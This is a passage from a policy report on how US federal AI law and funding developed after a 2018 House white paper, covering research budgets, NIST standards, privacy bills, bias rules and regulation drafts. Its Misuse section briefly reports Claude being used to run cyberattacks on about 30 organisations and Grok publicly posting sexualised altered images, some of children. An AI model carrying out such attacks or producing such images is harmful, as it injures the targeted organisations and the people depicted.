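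| Fiscal year | Civilian AI research | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 and 2019 | No comparable count | |
| 2020 | About $1.1 billion | Enacted |
| 2021 | $1.5 billion | Enacted |
| 2022 | $1.7 billion | Requested |
| 2023 | $3.1 billion | Actual, with some Defense Department offices |
| 2024 | $3.1 billion | Actual |
| 2025 | $3.3 billion | Estimate |
| 2026 | $2.2 billion | Requested |

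At least part of the 2023 jump comes from a change in what was counted. Federal Budget IQ (2023) noted that that year's report was the first to include all unclassified Defense Department programmes, making it hard to compare with earlier years. NITRD labels its 2023 figure non-defence, but the agencies it lists include several Defense Department offices.

The totals also depend heavily on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which accounted for about 41 percent of the civilian figure in 2024. More than three-quarters of its share came from programmes whose main subject was something other than AI, such as managing large sets of medical data. NSF's core programmes are probably a better guide. Kurose put them at more than $120 million in 2017, and by 2024 NSF reported $550 million. Relabelling may explain some of that increase, but probably not all of it.

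In May 2025 President Trump proposed cutting NSF's budget by $4.9 billion, or 55.8 percent, for fiscal 2026. Figures that NITRD published a year later show NSF's core AI programmes falling by 25 percent and its AI research as a whole by 42 percent. They contradict Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025), which reported that the request would keep AI and quantum research at the previous year's level.

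The same request would have cut AI research funding at five of the seven agencies for which the white paper wanted more money from Congress: NSF, NIH, DARPA, NASA and, very slightly, NIST. Homeland Security would have gained about $2 million, and the intelligence agencies' research arm does not appear in the tables. NITRD says the reductions appear partly because agencies usually spend more than the president requests. But the year before, the civilian request for AI and the later estimate of spending were both about $3.3 billion.

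Congress rejected most of the NSF cut. In January 2026 it gave the agency about $8.75 billion, roughly 3 percent less than the year before and more than twice the request. That is about half of the $17.8 billion that the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act authorized for 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, appropriations have mostly fallen short of authorized levels since 2023. NSF's budget is now about 17 percent larger than the $7.5 billion it had in 2017, while consumer prices have risen by about a third. NSF, the first agency on Hurd and Kelly's list, therefore did not get the steady growth that was their chief recommendation, although AI took a growing share of its budget.

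Research funding is still under pressure. Buntz (2026) reported in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* that the budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut civilian research by 10 percent while providing $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers. Private companies have taken over much of the role that the white paper expected federal research to play. SCSP (2024), a non-profit that the chairman of the national security commission founded to continue the commission's work, attributed America's strong position in AI to rich firms such as OpenAI and Google, but still wanted more public research because China was raising its spending and subsidizing computing power.

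### Standards

The National AI Initiative Act also required NIST to do much of what Clark had suggested in April 2018. NIST was to study how to measure AI systems, support voluntary technical standards and, within two years, produce a framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023, less than a month late.

The framework divides the work into four parts, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wants software to read scans, for example, would first decide who is responsible for it. It would then work out which patients an error could harm, test the software on patients like those, and decide whether to use it, restrict it or drop it. The framework is voluntary. It sets no pass mark, so two hospitals could follow it and accept very different error rates.

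The NIST framework fell short of the agreed standard that Hurd and Kelly wanted before any new regulation. In it, NIST acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk, much as Clark had told the subcommittee five years earlier. The framework did give companies and agencies a shared vocabulary for AI risk.

Congress's funding agreement for fiscal 2026 gives NIST $1.85 billion, $392 million more than in 2025, according to Federal Budget IQ. At least $55 million of it is for AI research and measurement, and up to $10 million of that can expand the work of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. But $55 million is about what NIST already spent on AI, and well below the $94 million that Congress had authorized for 2025. The centre exists by administrative decision, though a draft bill dated April 2026 from the U.S. House of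 Representatives (2026) would establish it in law.

### Skills and federal use of AI

Schatz and three other senators introduced the AI in Government Act in late September 2018, the same week the white paper came out, so the bill was too early to have drawn on it. Congress passed the act in December 2020 as part of a large spending law. The act set up a centre at GSA to help agencies adopt AI, gave OMB 270 days to issue guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI, and gave the government's personnel office 18 months to identify the skills AI jobs require and to create or update a job category for AI work.

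The personnel office published its list of skills in July 2023, about a year late. OMB's guidance was due in September 2021, but OMB didn't issue it until March 2024, after President Biden had ordered the office to write rules for agencies' use of AI. By then agencies had spent more than a year deciding what to do about ChatGPT without that guidance.

The AI Training Act, sponsored by senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, became law in October 2022. It gave OMB a year to set up an AI training programme for the federal employees who buy and manage technology, and requires regular updates to it. GSA ran courses in 2023, and thousands of employees signed up. The act is the closest match to the white paper's advice on training the government's workforce, though it covers only part of that workforce. Starting with buyers is sensible, because officials who do not understand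 a product cannot easily question the seller's claims.

In February 2018, Hurd promised to start asking agencies' technology chiefs about AI. The obvious place to do this was the Oversight Committee's scorecard, which grades how agencies manage technology under a 2014 law known as FITARA. Hurd questioned officials about AI in March, but none was an agency's chief information officer, and AI was not a graded category on later scorecards through at least 2024. He lost his chance to add it when Democrats won the House in November 2018 and the new majority did not keep his subcommittee.

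A December 2020 executive order did more than the scorecard to reveal how agencies were using AI, because it required them to publish lists of their uses. GAO examined 23 civilian agencies three years later and found that 20 had reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, though most of the lists had gaps or errors.

Congress did the least for workers outside government. Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, introduced the AI JOBS Act in January 2018, a month before Khosrowshahi endorsed it. The bill would only have required a Labor Department report, including on the training workers would need. Neither it nor a second version in 2019 passed out of committee.

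Members were still drafting similar provisions in 2026. *The Great American AI Act*, a House discussion draft, has sections on a research hub for AI and work, questions about AI in federal surveys, and detailed forecasts for the occupations most exposed to it. It would also set up a prize competition in forecasting, which might produce the economic models that Clark had found lacking in 2018. The April 2026 House draft would pay for AI scholarships and centres at community colleges. Retraining money is of limited use if nobody knows which jobs are disappearing, so the eight years without even the Labor Department's report were a loss.

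### A Grand Challenge

Federal agencies held AI contests like those Hurd and Kelly recommended, though nothing shows that they got the idea from the white paper. In March 2019 the agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, asked teams to predict unplanned hospital admissions from patients' claims records. The winner received $1 million in 2021. The contest had a clear goal and was close to what Hurd had described to reporters.

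DARPA ran a larger competition from 2023 to 2025, with a first prize of $4 million, in which teams built AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software. The competition addressed AI-assisted cyberattacks, a danger the white paper had raised, by improving defenders' tools.

The largest federal effort since then is the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up science with AI, which set 26 national science and technology challenges in February 2026. The Energy Department later announced 278 awards worth up to $5 billion in total to work on them, Skinner (2026) reported. The awards are grants to teams the department has already chosen, whereas DARPA's desert race offered a prize to whoever solved the problem first.

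## Did Congress act on privacy, bias, misuse and regulation?

Congress did much less about the risks described in the white paper than about research, data and training. By early December 2026 it had passed no general privacy law, no law on biased algorithms in business and no general law on AI. Its main law on misuse, passed in 2025, covers intimate images published without consent. Most of the other federal rules came from the White House, which allowed the next president to rewrite them in 2025.

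### Privacy

Hurd and Kelly did not ask for a general privacy law, but other members kept trying to write one. They came closest in July 2022, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. Earlier bills had failed over whether federal law should override state privacy laws and whether individuals could sue companies that broke the federal law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). The 2022 bill compromised by overriding most state laws but not all, and by giving people a limited right to sue. Both votes against it came from California Democrats, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, objected that it protected people less well than her state's law did. The full House never voted on it.

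That bill went further than the white paper on bias. It would have required large companies to assess whether their algorithms could cause harm, including discrimination, and to send the results to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection.

The next attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, began with similar provisions. That June, its sponsors cut the sections on civil rights and algorithms, along with a right to opt out of important decisions made by algorithm, according to Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup*. The bill still failed because many Republicans objected to the right to sue. The committee was due to vote on 27 June, but a Republican staff member announced the cancellation as members and the public were entering the room, according to IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*.

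House Republicans wrote the current privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats, and John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced it in April 2026. It would let people correct or delete their data and opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of profiling that leads to decisions with legal effect. Companies would need consent to use sensitive data. Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the law, and it would override every state law on the same subjects. The senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, said at a June hearing that Californians would lose the ability to delete their data from all data brokers in one step, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

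The bill would limit companies to the data they reasonably need for the purposes they disclose. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected that companies choose those purposes themselves, in policies that few people read. Her objection is especially serious for AI because models tend to improve with more data, so a company that listed "training AI models" as a purpose could argue that it needed almost any data. Some Republicans also had doubts about consent. Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted that he often scrolls through such policies and clicks "yes".

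The bill is unlikely to pass soon. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, a privacy organisation, called the chance of a general law before the end of the year "vanishingly small". (The 2022 bill did get out of committee, contrary to Quinlan's article.) Twenty-two states had privacy laws by June 2026. Each new one makes agreement on a federal law harder, because companies want a single national rule more, while more members of Congress have a state law to defend.

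Congress has moved faster on children's privacy. House leaders agreed in June 2026 to add privacy and data broker provisions to a children's internet safety bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). The House then passed the bill, but key senators opposed it for doing too little to hold technology companies accountable, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*. A Senate committee scheduled votes in August on its own bills, including a Youth AI Privacy Act. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, McKinney (2026) argued in *Tomorrow’s U.S. Senate Vote* that the package would itself invade privacy and censor speech.

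The white paper asked only that agencies review their own privacy rules, and there was no government-wide review. The closest step was in November 2020, when OMB told agencies to publish plans listing their legal powers over AI and any rules they intended to make. Two years later, Stanford researchers found that almost nine in ten of the agencies they examined had not published a plan. Individual regulators did better. In January 2025, for example, the FTC updated its children's privacy rule and said that companies need a parent's separate consent before they disclose a child's data to others for training AI.

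Neither approach does much about the government's own use of personal data. On 3 December 2026 Representative April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, introduced a Federal Data Stewardship Act to let Americans hold the administration accountable for how it treats their data, according to her announcement, *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026).

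### Bias

Three months after the white paper, Congress passed one law that came close to the "accountable and inspectable" standard. The First Step Act of December 2018 ordered the Justice Department to build a system for scoring how likely each federal prisoner is to reoffend. The department must publish the system, validate it every year and look for unwarranted disparities between demographic groups. A 2021 review found that the system overpredicted reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners. ProPublica had found much the same kind of fault, but this time the government had to look for it and publish the result.

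Idaho went further in 2019. It required makers of pretrial risk scores to open the data and records behind the scores to public inspection, and it let defendants see how a court had calculated their score. Congress has not set similar requirements for federal agencies in general.

Instead, most agencies received the demand through OMB. The Biden administration issued a memorandum in March 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it with another in April 2025. Both cover AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect someone's rights or safety, and exempt national security systems.

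| | March 2024 memorandum | April 2025 memorandum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | A single category, "high-impact" AI |
| Before use | Impact assessment, testing in realistic conditions and independent evaluation | Impact assessment with an independent review, and testing |
| Discrimination | Agencies must look for significant disparities between groups and reduce them | No separate duty, but the assessment must cover effects on civil rights |
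| People affected | Agencies must tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and offer human review and, where practicable, an opt-out | Agencies must offer human review and appeal where appropriate |
| Who can waive the rules | The agency's chief AI officer, in writing, with a report to OMB | The same officer, on similar terms; small pilots can also be exempt |
| Deadline | December 2024, with extensions | April 2026 |

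The two memoranda are more alike than the politics around them suggest. The most important loss is probably the duty to tell people when software helped to refuse their claims, because an appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know this. The waiver rules have a weakness in both versions, since the officer who grants a waiver works for the agency that wants it and is often also responsible for getting the agency to use more AI. The definition also has a gap, because an agency can argue that the rules don't apply if a score was only one factor among several and therefore not a "principal basis" for the decision.

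Isbell had wanted outsiders to be able to examine the training data, but neither memorandum gives them that right. They can instead read a public list of each agency's AI uses. In December 2022, Congress wrote these lists into law for five years. In December 2024, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and marked 227 as affecting rights or safety. Readers can learn from the lists that a system exists and roughly what it is for, but not whether it treats people fairly.

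A 2024 bill from Gary Peters and the Republican Thom Tillis would have put testing and oversight rules for federal AI into law, so a new administration could not have replaced them on its own. It cleared a Senate committee that July and got no further.

Bills aimed at companies did worse. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019. It would require large companies to follow FTC rules for assessing the automated systems they use in decisions about housing, credit, jobs and similar matters. Sponsors reintroduced it in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but no version has become law.

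Older laws address some of these issues. Congress decided decades ago that lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit, and in 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator told lenders that this rule still applies when they use complex algorithms. The rule bears on Etzioni's dilemma from the first hearing because it requires a reason however accurate the lender's method may be.

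### Misuse

The white paper's warnings about misuse have held up well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Hurd and Kelly had worried about AI making attacks more effective, but one operator's ability to run many attacks at once may be the more important change.

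They also worried about fabricated video, mainly as political disinformation, but much of the harm has been more personal. Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X told its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs so that the people in them appeared undressed, and Grok posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some of children.

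Congress had already addressed part of this problem in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, but they had a year to prepare, so this duty did not start until May 2026, four months after the Grok episode. The act mostly doesn't cover the makers of AI tools. Many of the Grok images showed people in bikinis or underwear, which may fall outside its definition of an intimate image. In response, the Senate passed a bill in January 2026 to let victims sue, but it still needed the House's approval.

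Congress has responded to political fakes mostly by paying for research. Laws from 2019 and 2020 ordered intelligence reports on foreign use of fabricated video, a prize for detecting it, and research at NSF and NIST. A bill to ban deceptive AI in federal election advertising cleared a Senate committee in May 2024, but the full Senate did not vote on it that year. After a faked recording of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their January 2024 primary, the Federal Communications Commission ruled within weeks that a 1991 law on robocalls covers AI voices.

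Breaking into a computer was already illegal, whatever tool the attacker used, but the law does little to stop attackers in Russia or China. Members have therefore looked more at defence. In October 2026 a bipartisan group proposed a bill that would have NIST write guidance against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, and have the government bring companies together on cyber defence (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance is meant more to protect American companies from copying than to protect the public from misuse, although a copied model may lack the original's safeguards.

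The government also found a way to apply export controls to AI, although Clark had told Issa that there was no specific thing to control. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, under an export law that Congress had passed in August 2018. The largest models now need thousands of specialised chips rather than consumer hardware. Successive administrations have changed the restrictions several times. The restrictions don't stop a criminal from renting access to an existing model.

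### Regulation

Hurd and Kelly wanted the government to check existing rules before adding new ones, and the first Trump administration took a similar approach. In guidance issued in November 2020, OMB told agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly slow AI down and to consider alternatives such as voluntary standards before regulating.

Biden moved away from this in October 2023 with an executive order. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty because Congress had never written it into law.

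States filled some of the gap. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires leading developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed in December. The debate in Washington turned to whether states should be allowed to regulate AI at all. In May 2025 the House voted to block most state AI laws for ten years as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or the courts can override those laws.

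The bills of 2026 offer companies relief from state regulation in return for accepting some federal oversight. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Leading laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic would face audits twice a year, and states could not enforce their laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. It would extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats until 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

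The freeze is narrower than the one the Senate rejected. It covers how companies develop AI, so on its face a state could still regulate how an employer uses AI to choose staff. The distinction may be hard to apply, because a rule against biased hiring software also affects how companies build it. House Democrats opposed the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

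By late July the House had another bill on the most advanced models, the FRONTIER Act. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for them. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would go further. It would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would let the government block unsafe models. It too would override state AI laws. Members were more willing to regulate AI than before, though McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, warned that it might not happen quickly. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

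A power to block AI models could meet the white paper's first condition for new regulation, a gap in existing rules, since no regulator can clearly stop a company from releasing a general-purpose model because it might help someone build a weapon. It fails the second condition, that an agreed safety standard should come before any new rule. Someone would have to decide which models are unsafe while researchers still disagree about how to measure safety. Waiting for a standard also has a drawback, since companies will release the models anyway. Regular audits are a reasonable compromise because they produce some of the evidence a standard would need.

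### Hurd, Kelly and the subcommittee after 2018

Hurd and Kelly continued their work through the Bipartisan Policy Center, which published a series of AI papers in 2020. According to the center's *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers*, the two members gave guidance throughout the drafting, and Amazon, Palantir and Workday were among the companies that paid for the work. All three sell AI products or services, including Workday's hiring software, so they had an interest in what Congress did, but that does not show that they shaped the advice. The national security paper recommended better testing and narrowly targeted export controls. Its advice on both was more specific than that in the 2018 white paper, which the center used as its starting point.

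House Resolution 1250 of December 2020, which came out of this project, sets out principles for a national AI strategy, including on the workforce, research, national security and ethics. Only the House adopted it, and it is non-binding and provides no money. Shapiro had suggested a similar statement, but with a goal and a date.

Hurd left Congress in January 2021 and joined OpenAI's board that May. He stepped down in 2023 to run for president. In January 2024 he argued in Politico Magazine that developers of powerful AI should need a permit. This was a large change from 2018, when he was undecided about strict controls and told OODA Loop only that the country should lead in establishing the ethics of AI. His experience on the board of a leading laboratory gives his view some weight. Critics say permits protect established companies, which would have included OpenAI, from new competitors.

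Kelly stayed in the House and in 2019 joined the Energy and Commerce Committee, which writes privacy bills. She could do more about privacy there than at Oversight.

Democrats dropped the old subcommittee in 2019 and gave its work on information technology to a panel on government operations. Republicans revived the subcommittee in January 2023 as the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation, under Nancy Mace of South Carolina. It held a hearing on AI that March. One witness was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI.

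The House's next broad study came from a new task force of 24 members, which the leaders of both parties appointed in February 2024, with Obernolte as chair and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. The members included Issa but not Kelly. Their December 2024 report runs to more than 250 pages and makes 89 recommendations. It covers subjects that the white paper left out or barely touched, such as copyright, energy use and whether to override state laws.

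"Rise of the Machines" and the task force's report are surprisingly close on regulation, given that ChatGPT came out between them. The task force also preferred to leave AI to the regulators of each industry, check what existing law covers and add rules gradually. On privacy, it wanted laws that apply to all technologies. It was cautious about overriding state laws and recommended studying the existing rules first. Eighteen months later, its chairman published a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years.
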